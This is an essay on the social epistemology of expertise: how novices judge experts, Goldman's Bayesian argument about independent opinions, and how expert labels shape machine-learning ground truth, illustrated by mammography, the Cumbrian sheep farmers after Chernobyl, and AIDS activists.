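# The Social Epistemology of Expertise: Whose Knowledge Counts in Machine-Learning Systems

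## What does it mean to call expertise social?

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things from and with one another. Expertise is one of its main subjects because people can check only a little of what they rely on and have to take someone's word for the rest. Sociologists also study expertise, but they focus more on how a person becomes an expert and who gets to count as one. Both fields are relevant to machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to examples, because someone has to supply the examples and someone has to decide which answers are right.

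A team that wants a model to find breast cancer on mammograms needs thousands of images, and people to label each one "malignant" or "benign". Radiologists are the obvious choice, but they often disagree, and they miss some cancers. According to *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), up to 12% of US breast cancers go unnoticed at the first mammogram. The team could instead use biopsy results or follow patients' records for years. But a patient usually has a biopsy only after a radiologist has found something suspicious, so biopsy results still depend on radiologists' judgement and leave out the cancers nobody suspected.

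For some tasks, no later test shows whether the expert was right. Radiologists estimate the age of a child's skeleton by matching an X-ray of the hand to the closest picture in a medical atlas. Hospitals use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day.

If someone asks the team why it trusts the radiologists it picked, it might mention where they trained, that a medical board certified them, or that they work with good scanners and pathologists. These are all social facts, but about different things, and "expertise is social" can mean any of them.

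### Learning, recognition and use

The claim about training is that people learn expertise in communities. The sociologist Harry Collins has done most to develop it. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) describes becoming an expert as joining the social life of a field until one uses its concepts and skills fluently. Much of what one learns this way is tacit, meaning that practitioners use it without having put it into words. In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, Collins (2018) points out that wearing brown shoes is not an expertise, since nobody needs a community to learn it. Speaking English is an expertise, though it goes unnoticed in England because almost everyone there has it.

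The claim about certification is that communities recognise expertise, largely through credentials such as the degrees, licences and posts that institutions grant as signs of competence. Recognition affects whether experts are believed. The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, in The Brains Blog's *Expertise and Society*, compares the expert whom novices do not recognise to Cassandra, who spoke the truth but was not believed. Some writers go further and hold that recognition is what makes someone an expert. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, quotes one of them, Matt Stichter, whose reply to anyone who declares "I'm an expert" is "Only if we say you are".

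Expertise is social in its use, since experts exercise their competence through networks of people and tools. Uygun Tunç (2022) observes in *We should redefine scientific expertise* that the typical scientist now depends on complex instruments and the work of specialists in other fields, and only partly understands either. In a large collaboration, the competence behind a result may belong to the group, with no single member able to vouch for all of it.

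Learning a skill from other people plainly doesn't make expertise a mere label, or truth relative to a group. Someone who learns to swim at a club can still swim after the club closes. Watson adds that the fastest runner still finishes first even though people invented seconds and minutes.

Collins refuses to define experts as people who are right, so on his account one can be an expert in astrology just as in astronomy. His reason is mostly methodological, though the position sounds like relativism. Scientists at the frontier disagree, and a sociologist who wants to know how they reach agreement can't begin by deciding who is correct. An expert may therefore be wrong, which supposes that there is something to be wrong about. Collins and Robert Evans also insist that expertise is "real", and in *Third Wave of Science Studies* they want to treat it as more than the outcome of rival claims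 to be an expert. A reviewer in American Scientist complained that in their later book they dismiss relational theories too quickly and so lose sight of how expertise is embedded in society. The complaint may well be fair, but one can accept it and still think that a surgeon's skill consists of more than other people's opinion of the surgeon.

The label view is most plausible as a claim about recognition. Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, uses two historical cases against it. Geologists mocked Alfred Wegener, a climate scientist, for proposing that continents move, and evidence supported him after his death. Andrew Wakefield had medical credentials and a paper in *The Lancet* when he linked vaccines to autism, but the research was fraudulent. Wakefield is the better example, since being right about one large claim does not by itself make a person an expert. Miranda Vilchis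 also argues that if recognition made experts, the same person could be an expert and a non-expert at once. This is less convincing, because a defender can reply that the person is an expert for some people and not for others. Miranda Vilchis says much the same about a school sprinting champion, who is an expert locally but not globally. Eder and Brössel give a simpler argument in *Experts*. If expertise were only a reputation for expertise, calling a widely admired quack a fake would be a contradiction, which it obviously isn't.

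In a network, competence belongs to the people and their equipment together. A radiologist can diagnose very little without a scanner, but whether the shadow on the image is a tumour does not depend on how many people and machines it took to see it.

Goldman traces a more political version of the label view to Michel Foucault and Jürgen Habermas, in which what passes for expert knowledge is ideology presented as neutral fact. He answers that if the supposed facts are false, then the people who asserted them were pseudo-experts, and society needed more accurate specialists to contradict them. This seems logically right, but it is little help to anyone who had to decide at the time whom to believe, which is the problem of the novice.

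### Four definitions and three awkward people

If expertise is real, it should be possible to say what it is. Eder and Brössel report that no definition is widely accepted, and the main candidates classify hard cases differently. Three people make useful tests. One is an undergraduate who has taken a chemistry course, an example from Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?*. Another is the largely self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, before other mathematicians knew of him. The third is Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist with many awards and much research funding, who turned out in 2011 to have been making up his data.

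| An expert is someone who… | The undergraduate | Ramanujan, unknown | Stapel, before 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the field than most people (veritistic) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| can help others solve problems in the field that they could not solve alone (functional) | Yes, if the others are beginners | Yes, if he can get his results across | Yes |
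| can contribute to the field's progress (research-oriented) | No | Yes | Yes in ability, though his papers did the opposite |
| has a reputation as an expert (reputational) | Perhaps at home | No | Yes |

The veritistic definition could count a chemistry undergraduate as an expert, because she knows more chemistry than most people, who have never studied it at college. Goldman, who favours this approach, suggests that an expert must also have a very substantial number of true beliefs, but he admits that this threshold is vague. The definition also requires an expert to have fewer false beliefs than most people, which causes a different problem. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce gives the example of a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with conventional medical trials. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, but the oncologists testing it are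 still the people to ask about it, even though they probably have several.

Raising the threshold does not help with Croce's other example, a ski instructor who memorises the answers to 10,000 physiology questions so that his brother can cheat in an exam. The instructor has many true beliefs about physiology but is not a physiologist. Croce thinks he lacks understanding, a grasp of how the facts fit together. Fileva agrees that understanding matters and adds that experts must be able to form their own judgements, as a pathologist does by examining tissue.

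The functional definition, also Goldman's, includes too many people and may exclude some who belong. A grandmother with a vague idea of how fish breathe can help a grandson who has none. A brilliant chemist who works alone and cannot explain anything helps no layperson, but her discoveries seem enough to make her an expert. Goldman grants that teaching is arguably a separate skill.

Croce's own account is research-oriented. It defines an expert as someone who can advance the field by giving true answers to its open questions, which takes understanding along with traits such as curiosity and perseverance. This handles the cases of the grandmother and the ski instructor well. But Eder and Brössel ask whether it excludes most doctors, engineers and architects, who use science without adding to it. If it does, it would also exclude many of the radiologists whom the mammogram team might hire.

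In *Experts*, Grundmann rejects all four and offers a definition based on evidence. An expert has more evidence about the field than most people, has better skills for reasoning from it, and is sufficiently competent as a result. Neither the undergraduate nor the ski instructor qualifies, because the undergraduate is not competent enough and the ski instructor cannot reason from evidence at all. Grundmann leaves understanding out of the definition because of Ramanujan, who reached correct results without proofs and, Grundmann says, without understanding why they were correct. Eder and Brössel doubt this reading because G. H. Hardy, the mathematician who brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, described insights that look to them like a model case of grasping a subject.

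Stapel knew the theories of his field and designed good experiments, but then invented the results. Uygun Tunç concludes that the definition of a scientific expert must include honesty, and defines one as a reliable informant who asserts things competently, honestly and completely. Grundmann's less drastic solution is to distinguish being an expert from making a particular judgement that manifests expertise. On this view, Stapel had the competence, but his papers did not come from it. This seems to describe what happened better, but anyone who needs answers, including a team looking for labels, needs a reliable informant in Uygun Tunç's sense.

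Accounts of expertise still disagree about whether someone can be an expert in a field whose central claims are false. Grundmann holds that the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, because nobody can judge character from the shape of a skull. By Collins's criterion, phrenologists who mastered the practice of their group were experts in phrenology. Grundmann is asking whom to believe, while Collins is asking what a person has mastered. A hospital has reason to ask both questions, because radiologists may share a training, agree with one another and still be wrong about a patient.

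On the safest definition, an expert is someone much more competent in a field than most people, whether or not anyone has recognized it.

### Where people's knowledge enters a model

A machine-learning project starts with problem formulation, the decision about what a system should predict or do, and for what purpose. "Find breast cancer" is too vague to be a task for a computer. The team might want to predict the chance that a visible lesion is malignant, or the chance that the patient will develop cancer within two years, and these predictions need different data and a different judge of the right answer. One tool in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues took a single mammogram, outlined each lesion, classified it as malignant or benign, and combined the results into a probability for the whole image. Somebody decided that this probability was useful, and that kind of decision draws, or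 should draw, on clinical knowledge, as well as on opinions about which mistakes are worst.

Then the team collects training data, the examples from which the model will learn patterns. Hospital staff have already shaped these data by deciding whom to scan and how, and the team shapes them further by choosing what to leave out. For example, that tool had only one image, while a radiologist usually weighs a mammogram together with many other sources of medical information.

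Each example needs a label, the answer that the model should give for it. An annotator is a person who attaches labels, and ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) explains that ground truth generally means information known to be true from objective, empirical evidence, but in AI it means whatever the training data contain. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) has run a session on the gap between these two meanings. The session covers the limits of radiology reports, pathology findings and clinical outcomes as sources of labels, and participants try to define the ground truth for a sample case to see how expert readings vary. Experts' knowledge enters most directly at the labeling stage, as a verdict that usually comes without the reasoning behind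 it.

The tools in the hospital study were neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. During training, the computer compares the model's output for an example with the label, changes the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this many times. If *x* is an image, *y* its label and *f*(*x*) the model's output, the aim is to find weights that make the average of loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) small, where "loss" measures how far apart the output and label are. Engineers contribute their knowledge when they choose the network and the loss. The label *y* is what the annotator decided, and no term in the formula represents the patient's actual condition.

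To test a model, developers set aside labelled examples it has not seen and count how often its answers match the labels. A test becomes a benchmark when many developers use the same examples and scoring rule to compare their models. Whoever assembled the benchmark has decided for all of them what a good answer is. A common score in medical imaging is the area under the curve, or AUC, which summarises how well a model avoids both false alarms and misses. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen example labelled positive above a randomly chosen example labelled negative, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Lebovitz and colleagues cite a lung cancer tool whose creators reported an AUC of 0.944.

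Suppose the test images include 100 cancers, and the radiologists whose readings serve as ground truth missed 12 of them. A model that copies the radiologists exactly misses the same 12 and gets a perfect score. If it also caught one of the 12, its score would fall. Labels from biopsies and long-term records, where they exist, would correct some of these errors.

The people who will use a model are usually the last to contribute their knowledge to it. Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital, following 23 managers, most of whom also read scans daily or weekly, as they assessed five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in the department's own trials. Under US rules at the time, a tool in clinical use was a frozen copy of the trained model, and any improvement required another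 round of regulatory approval.

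## How can an outsider tell who is an expert?

A novice is someone who cannot judge a field's claims directly and has to judge the people who make them. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, focuses on the harder case in which two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice has to decide which to believe.

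A juror may hear one pathologist call a death an accident and another call it murder. Unlike a third pathologist, she has no opinions about pathology that she trusts enough to test their testimony against. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman grants that the juror lacks the experts' reasons for their conclusions, but thinks she may still have reasons to believe that one expert's case is better than the other's. Similarly, someone who did not see a robbery can find out which of two eyewitnesses was there and which has poor eyesight.

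### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things that might help an outsider: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who judge experts), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Most of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check from her own knowledge. She also can't easily judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But she can notice that one pathologist answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman takes as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can tell a real rebuttal from one that only sounds good.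 If jurors can't, a well-prepared debater should beat any genuine expert who is not also good at debating.

Appraisals by meta-experts are easier to find, since they include credentials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes that novices rank experts by credentials, from people with an undergraduate degree up to active researchers with major awards, and thinks a web search is enough to do it. The search will not show whether the institutions that granted the credentials judged well. Levy also points out that in long-running disputes, people on both sides tend to have excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, who supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

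Interests are often fairly easy to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a good reason to be careful with company-sponsored reports, although it does not show which of them are wrong. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to see, because there may be no unbiased rival for comparison. For example, researchers might all exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of roughly this, and Levy thinks it takes expertise to explain why government grants distort research less than industry money does.

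Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence, but checking whether the expert's past answers were right seems to require the knowledge the novice lacks. Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people in the street there will be able to see for themselves on the day. If someone keeps getting such answers right, and there were too many possible answers for lucky guesses, the novice can infer that this person knows something she doesn't. She can then extend her trust to people whom proven experts have trained or vouched for.

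A juror cannot look up two witnesses' track records in the middle of a trial. Even a visible success may prove less than it seems to. Levy observes that brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

### Counting experts

Suppose that nine more pathologists agree with one of the witnesses. It seems obvious that this should count for a lot, but Goldman argues that it may count for nothing. His argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief when new evidence comes in. Write H for the claim and X for the first expert's endorsement of it. The rule is then:

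odds on H after the endorsement = odds before × P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)

The weight of an expert's endorsement depends on how likely the expert would be to give it if the claim were true, compared with if it were false. An expert who endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true. A novice who started at even odds should therefore move to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence, after hearing the endorsement.

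Now a second expert, Y, endorses the claim as well. The novice multiplies the odds again, this time by:

P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)

This fraction compares how likely Y is to agree with the first expert if that expert is right versus wrong. If Y is just as reliable and reached the view independently, the fraction is 4 again and the odds rise to 16 to 1. With ten such experts, the odds are 4^10 to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1.

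But suppose the first expert is a guru and Y believes whatever the guru believes. Y is then certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many such followers agree. The same is true of a follower who adopts only 40% of the guru's opinions but is as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The guru's slavish followers are as accurate as the guru, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

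Most experts are somewhere in between. If Y would agree 90% of the time when the first expert is right and 60% of the time when the first expert is wrong, the fraction is 1.5, and the odds rise from 4:1 to 6:1. Goldman describes two ways an expert can have a fraction above 1. One is to reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as another experiment. The other is to examine a colleague's reasoning critically enough that they might have caught a mistake.

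A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three independent experts support a claim, each with a fraction of 4, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour. If an equally reliable expert with nine blind followers opposes it, all ten together only divide the odds by 4, leaving 16 to 1 in favour. In Goldman's own example, even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew roughly how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

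This requires the novice to know how independent the experts are. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that she may assume independence until she has evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same person. Levy adds that scientists depend on one another all the time, and usually should. They rely on co-authors' results that they could not reproduce, and they ignore lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. Climate sceptics call this groupthink, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to say how much deference is too much. Such knowledge does seem necessary to work out exactly how independent the experts are, but a novice can sometimes find out that two laboratories ran separate experiments, which is enough to show that the second result adds some evidence.

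### Bad meteorologists who are good judges of meteorologists

Goldman's conclusion about the guru rests on what Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls the non-independence principle: if a novice knows that several people's opinions depend entirely on one another, she should give weight to only one of them. Coady argues that this is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecast for Porto Alegre, Brazil. Several sensible people repeat a meteorologist's prediction that the day will be cold. They would have repeated the opposite prediction too, but they follow this meteorologist because they know how often the forecasts come true. Even if they are bad at meteorology, they may be good at judging meteorologists, in which case their agreement is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

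Suppose, for example, that a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). If she previously thought a cold day was as likely as not, a forecast of cold makes her 70% confident of one. She then learns that her neighbour, who knows nothing about the weather but has looked into the forecaster's record, accepts the forecast. If people like the neighbour accept the forecasts of 80% of good forecasters and 20% of useless ones, she should now be 80% confident that the forecaster is good and 82% confident that the day will be cold, up from 70%.

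Barnett convincingly explains where the extra support comes from in *Belief Dependence*. He imagines a student who copies a classmate's exam answer after checking that the classmate is good at logic. The favourable check is a reason to trust the classmate's answer, and it would have been just as good a reason if the student had missed the exam. Similarly, the neighbour's opinion of the forecaster gives the novice some support, but once she knows that opinion, hearing the neighbour repeat each morning's forecast adds none.

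Goldman's formula can accommodate the neighbour. Because the novice isn't sure the forecaster is good, she should expect the neighbour to agree more often with correct forecasts than with wrong ones, and with these numbers the fraction is about 1.95. So Coady seems to be right that followers can count as evidence when they have chosen whom to follow, though he offers only a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

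The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a similar point about experts who rely on other experts. In Alves and Posselt's version, a food analyst tests a pizza and reports traces of gluten. A second analyst has not tested it, but agrees after hearing the explanation and comparing it with her own knowledge. Her agreement supports the report further if she might have caught a mistake, but not if everyone knew beforehand that she would accept whatever her colleague reported.

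### The case for giving up

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources are good and that people use them, but denies that they can help a novice who has no idea whom to trust, or who already trusts the wrong people. A newspaper reader who believes a climate scientist because the scientist holds a university post is extending her existing trust in universities to one more person. A climate sceptic does the same with the institutions that sceptics trust. Both have already checked credentials, so telling them to check would not help.

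There is some indirect evidence that people do behave like this. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) reports that nobody has systematically studied how novices choose experts, so it draws on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages in general. In that review, people consider a speaker's past performance, access to the facts and likely motives, as well as what the majority thinks, which is close to Goldman's list. *Non experts* also describes regular departures from this pattern, often along cultural lines, and criticizes philosophers who follow Goldman for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased.

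Levy's main argument compares novices with experts who stray outside their own fields, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A specialist in the evolution of viruses trespasses, for example, by deciding whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Trespassers are usually unreliable, even though they are experts in something. A novice who decides for herself that a field suffers from groupthink, or that its funding has corrupted it, is also settling questions outside her competence, and with less training. She can't even be sure of recognising a trespasser. Climate science needs physicists, so she can't tell just from William Happer's field whether he is trespassing when he, as a physicist, denies that people are causing climate change.

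Levy would therefore put less effort into advising novices and more into improving their surroundings, so that reliable news sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. When cities grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations and regulation partly replaced personal reputation, and Levy hopes for something similar here. One obvious difficulty, which Levy partly acknowledges, is that whoever decides which sources are reliable will be tempted to abuse that power.

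The argument is strong for public disputes that somebody pays to keep going, but weaker as a general judgment of Goldman's sources. Levy remarks that disputes tend not to last when a track record is easy to read, so anyone who studies only lasting disputes will mostly find cases where the sources failed. People routinely choose competent plumbers without controversy. A novice who can test the experts before relying on them is also much better off than someone reading about a scientific dispute in the news.

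### What does a credential measure?

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement. Certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and know or believe the propositions that the certifiers consider fundamental. A credential is evidence of competence if the certifiers know their subject, but otherwise it shows only that the candidate learned what they taught. Its value as evidence therefore depends heavily on who accepts the certifiers and why.

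The social theorist Stephen Turner sorts experts by the audience that grants them authority. There are five kinds in the scheme, which Tim Hayward summarises on the P2P Foundation's wiki:

- Experts whom more or less everyone in a society accepts, such as physicists and doctors.
- Experts whom particular individuals accept, such as consultants and the authors of self-help books.
- Experts whom only their own group accepts, such as the theologians of a sect.
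- Experts who address the public with the support of influential parties who want their opinions to prevail.
- Experts whose audience is officials with the power to act on their advice, whether or not the public has heard of them.

In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, Turner (2001) asks whether expert authority is compatible with democracy. The public can often refuse to accept an expert, and many who claim expertise fail to win acceptance. Experts who answer only to officials seem to escape this public check, but Turner concludes that expertise and liberal democracy can in principle coexist.

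A credential always shows acceptance by a particular body. It measures competence only to the extent that someone has checked the work of the people certified against results the certifying body does not control. A medical degree and a sect's diploma both show acceptance, but a patient can often see whether a treatment worked, while the sect alone decides whether its theologians are right. Wide acceptance is not a substitute for such a check. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, which has plenty of credentials but, according to Dawes, much less real expertise than they suggest.

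Collins and Evans call Turner's classification useful but object that it does not deal with levels of competence. It can explain why people accept radiologists as a group, but it can't identify which radiologist is good enough to read a difficult scan. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the pair's later work, judging by credentials leaves out uncertified experts, and judging by track record leaves out experts who are new to a public debate.

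### Developers as novices

Developers are usually novices in the field they model. The engineers building a tool to find breast cancer cannot tell from a mammogram whether the radiologist they hired has read it correctly. What follows applies the arguments above to developers' position and does not report how they choose experts in practice.

A team hiring radiologists has a great advantage over a juror because it can test candidates before hiring them. The team could collect old mammograms from women whose later medical records show whether they developed cancer, hide the outcomes, and ask each radiologist to read the images. An outsider could not have checked the answers when the scans were taken, but the team can now look them up in the records. For the age of a child's skeleton, however, no later event reveals the answer. A candidate's track record at that task shows only how often they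 agreed with earlier radiologists, so the team must again rely on how many experts agree.

The team can also ask about interests. A radiologist might own shares in a company that sells such tools, or have a reason to hurry because they earn a fee per image. Developers have interests too, and one who wants a clean dataset quickly may prefer the expert who never answers "I can't tell". Credentials are quick to check and should keep out impostors, but they don't show which of two certified radiologists is better at reading a particular kind of scan. A senior colleague's recommendation might, in which case the team is trusting the colleague, as Levy describes.

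Labels usually come without reasons, so the arguments behind them are easily lost. The team could ask two radiologists who disagree about an image to explain their readings to each other while an engineer listens. The engineer might notice that one radiologist never answers the other's main objection, but could not judge whether a shadow's edge is as irregular as one of them insists.

Agreement among annotators seems to be the simplest evidence to gather, since a computer can count the labels already on file, but it is weaker when the annotators share the same training. Suppose ten annotators all label a lesion malignant. If they were independent, and each label favoured the truth by 4 to 1, the odds that the lesion is malignant would be over a million to one. But the team trained all ten on one guideline, which tells them what to look for and what to call it, so their labels aren't independent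 and the real odds could be much lower.

In an example from Barnett, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, and one person, Dawn, judges it from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn calls a chicken female and everyone else calls it male, the two answers are equally likely to be correct. The millions of opinions count as one, even if those people never copied one another or met, because an observer who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

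Ten annotators who apply a guideline perfectly likewise count as one. If the guideline gives the right answer for 80% of lesions, their ten identical labels are 80% likely to be right, the same as a single label. Real annotators make slips, and having more annotators helps correct these. If each independently misapplies the guideline to one lesion in ten, a single label is right 74% of the time, while a label on which all ten agree is almost exactly 80% likely to be right. That improvement may well be worth paying for, but no method of combining the labels can correct the guideline's own mistakes, because all ten annotators share them.

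In practice, a guideline leaves gaps that radiologists fill from their own training, so ten annotators who share one probably provide more evidence than one independent radiologist but less than ten. They provide even less evidence if the team drops anyone who departs from the guideline, because the team could have predicted the remaining annotators' answers from it. The guideline may still be a good idea, because without it one annotator might count borderline lesions as malignant and another might not, and they would be answering different questions. But to find out whether the guideline itself is right, the team needs a radiologist who did not learn from it, or an outcome that does not depend on any annotator's judgment.

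## Can people without credentials be experts?

A team that searches for experts by their credentials will miss anyone whose skill no institution has certified. Sociologists' standard example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who had to deal with government scientists after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, by the sociologist Brian Wynne, tells their story using long interviews. The government needed both the scientists' knowledge of radiation and the farmers' knowledge of sheep to manage the emergency.

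### A ban for three weeks

Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium out of the Chernobyl cloud and onto the British uplands. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. But *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Farmers could tolerate this because very few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August.

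The forecast of three weeks was reasonable if one accepted the scientists' assumptions. A lamb excretes about half of its caesium every 12 days, so after 21 days a lamb that started at 1,500 would be down to:

1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 446 becquerels per kilogram

This is right only if the lamb stops taking in caesium. The scientists thought it would, because their model came from lowland clay soils. When rain washes caesium off the grass there, it binds to the clay and plants can no longer take it up. But upland soil is acid and peaty, and caesium stays chemically mobile in peat. The grass took it up again, the lambs ate the new growth, and their caesium levels stayed high. At the end of July the government extended the ban indefinitely, though for a smaller area.

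Wynne does not credit the farmers with spotting the mistake about the soil. Some ecologists said afterwards that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government, whose advisers paid more attention to physics. Wynne considers the matter too complicated to settle. If the ecologists were right, the government could have avoided its worst error by listening to other credentialed scientists.

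### Grass, fences and straw

The farmers' knowledge became important once the ban had no end date. A Cumbrian hill farm has rough grazing on the fells, or high ground, but only a little good grass in the valley. By late summer there are more lambs than the valley can feed, so the farmer has to sell them before the grass runs out. The scientists still expected the contamination to fall soon and advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass a little longer. One farmer told Wynne that this would have reduced the valley to a desert in days. It would also have harmed the next year's lambs.

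Even choosing when to sell takes skill. Once a farmer has sold twenty fat lambs, the next twenty fatten faster because they have more to eat. Nisbet adds that farmers also consider price trends, disease, the condition of the ewes and their own need for cash. Some farmers took the advice to wait, but the contamination did not fall, and they lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

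The clearest case of ignored advice was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts of it on fenced plots to compare the sheep on them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition inside a fence, ruining the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later quietly abandoned it for the reasons the farmers had given. This is the best evidence in the study that the farmers were experts, because they correctly predicted a result.

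Other mistakes were more basic. One official expected caesium levels to fall when the sheep were eating imported feed, such as straw. A farmer told Wynne that no sheep would even look at straw.

The farmers had learned their trade from the generation before them, and nobody had written it down. Wynne thinks this is partly why the scientists did not recognise it as knowledge. But most of the evidence comes from the farmers, so it is less clear what the scientists thought when they heard the warnings.

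The scientists also lost credibility by sounding certain, being wrong and not admitting it. Farmers who watched them at work saw how much the readings varied. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed after the monitor tested them again. The variation may not have been a sign of bad science, since it is hard to hold a counter against a sheep that keeps jumping about, but the official statements had given no hint of it.

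Many farmers also believed that the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex, though their knowledge of sheep was no help in judging this. A reactor fire at the site in 1957, when it was called Windscale, had spread caesium over much the same hills. The scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by comparing two forms of the element, caesium-137 and caesium-134. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield, because caesium-134 decays much faster. They found the Chernobyl ratio and declared that the caesium had not come from Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of it was from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

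The farmers were right that some of the contamination was older, although Wynne gives no figure for Sellafield's share. Some of their arguments were weak. One farmer, for example, had noticed that steam from the plant's cooling towers hit the fells just where the radiation was highest. But when Wynne asked why they doubted the scientists' ratio, many of them talked about the secrecy after the fire. Wynne did not at first see this as an answer, but it was a good one, because the farmers were novices in the chemistry of caesium and were judging the experts by their track record.

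### Twenty-six years of measuring sheep

The restrictions initially covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep, about a fifth of all the sheep in the United Kingdom. In August 1986 the ministry started a scheme called Mark and Release, in which a monitor measured the caesium in live sheep on the farm. Farmers could sell an animal that was over the limit, but it was marked with indelible paint, and nobody could slaughter it until it had passed another test. Lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply, waited for the caesium to leave their bodies, and sold them at a large profit.

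The number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by around 90% by August 1990, but hardly changed over the next ten years. In that time, Nisbet reports, farmers and scientists gradually learned to work together. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. They came to trust scientists from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a local research centre, who lived nearby, spoke plainly and were open about what they did not know. They also got on well with the ministry's local officials, but never trusted the central government again.

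In 1997 the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body that advised on radiation, asked farmers and other interested groups about alternatives to measuring every sheep. These included bringing in clean feed, improving the upland pasture, and giving sheep a large pill containing Prussian Blue, a pigment that reduces the uptake of caesium in the gut. Many of the ideas failed because farmers or other groups objected that they would damage protected landscapes, spoil the meat's natural image, cost too much or work on only a few farms. The restrictions stayed in force until 1 June 2012.

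Nisbet, who co-wrote the board's report on these talks, judges the cooperation a success. It seems to have made the controls easier to bear and eliminated impractical ideas, but it took years to develop and did not end the restrictions early. During the first two decades, most of those consulted preferred to keep the existing scheme.

### Activists who learned the language of medicine

In 1986, people with AIDS in the United States were waiting for drugs. *AIDS and Objectivity*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that in September of that year a senior health official said that a drug called AZT held great promise for prolonging some patients' lives. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT in early 1987, and the drug's development helped start a long conflict over how the agency tests and approves drugs.

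In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) studied AIDS activists who wanted a say in clinical trials, which test whether a drug is safe and works. Many belonged to ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which had committees devoted to treatment and data. The activists began as outsiders, but by the mid-1990s some were voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversee AIDS drug development. Activists also sat as representatives at the FDA meetings that consider drugs for approval.

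Epstein attributes the AIDS activists' success to four tactics. They learned the language and culture of medical research, and they established themselves as the political representatives of people with AIDS. They combined arguments about knowledge with arguments about ethics, which they could do because a trial's design affects both what researchers learn and how they treat the patients in it. They also took sides in disputes about method that researchers were already having, so some experts agreed with them from the start.

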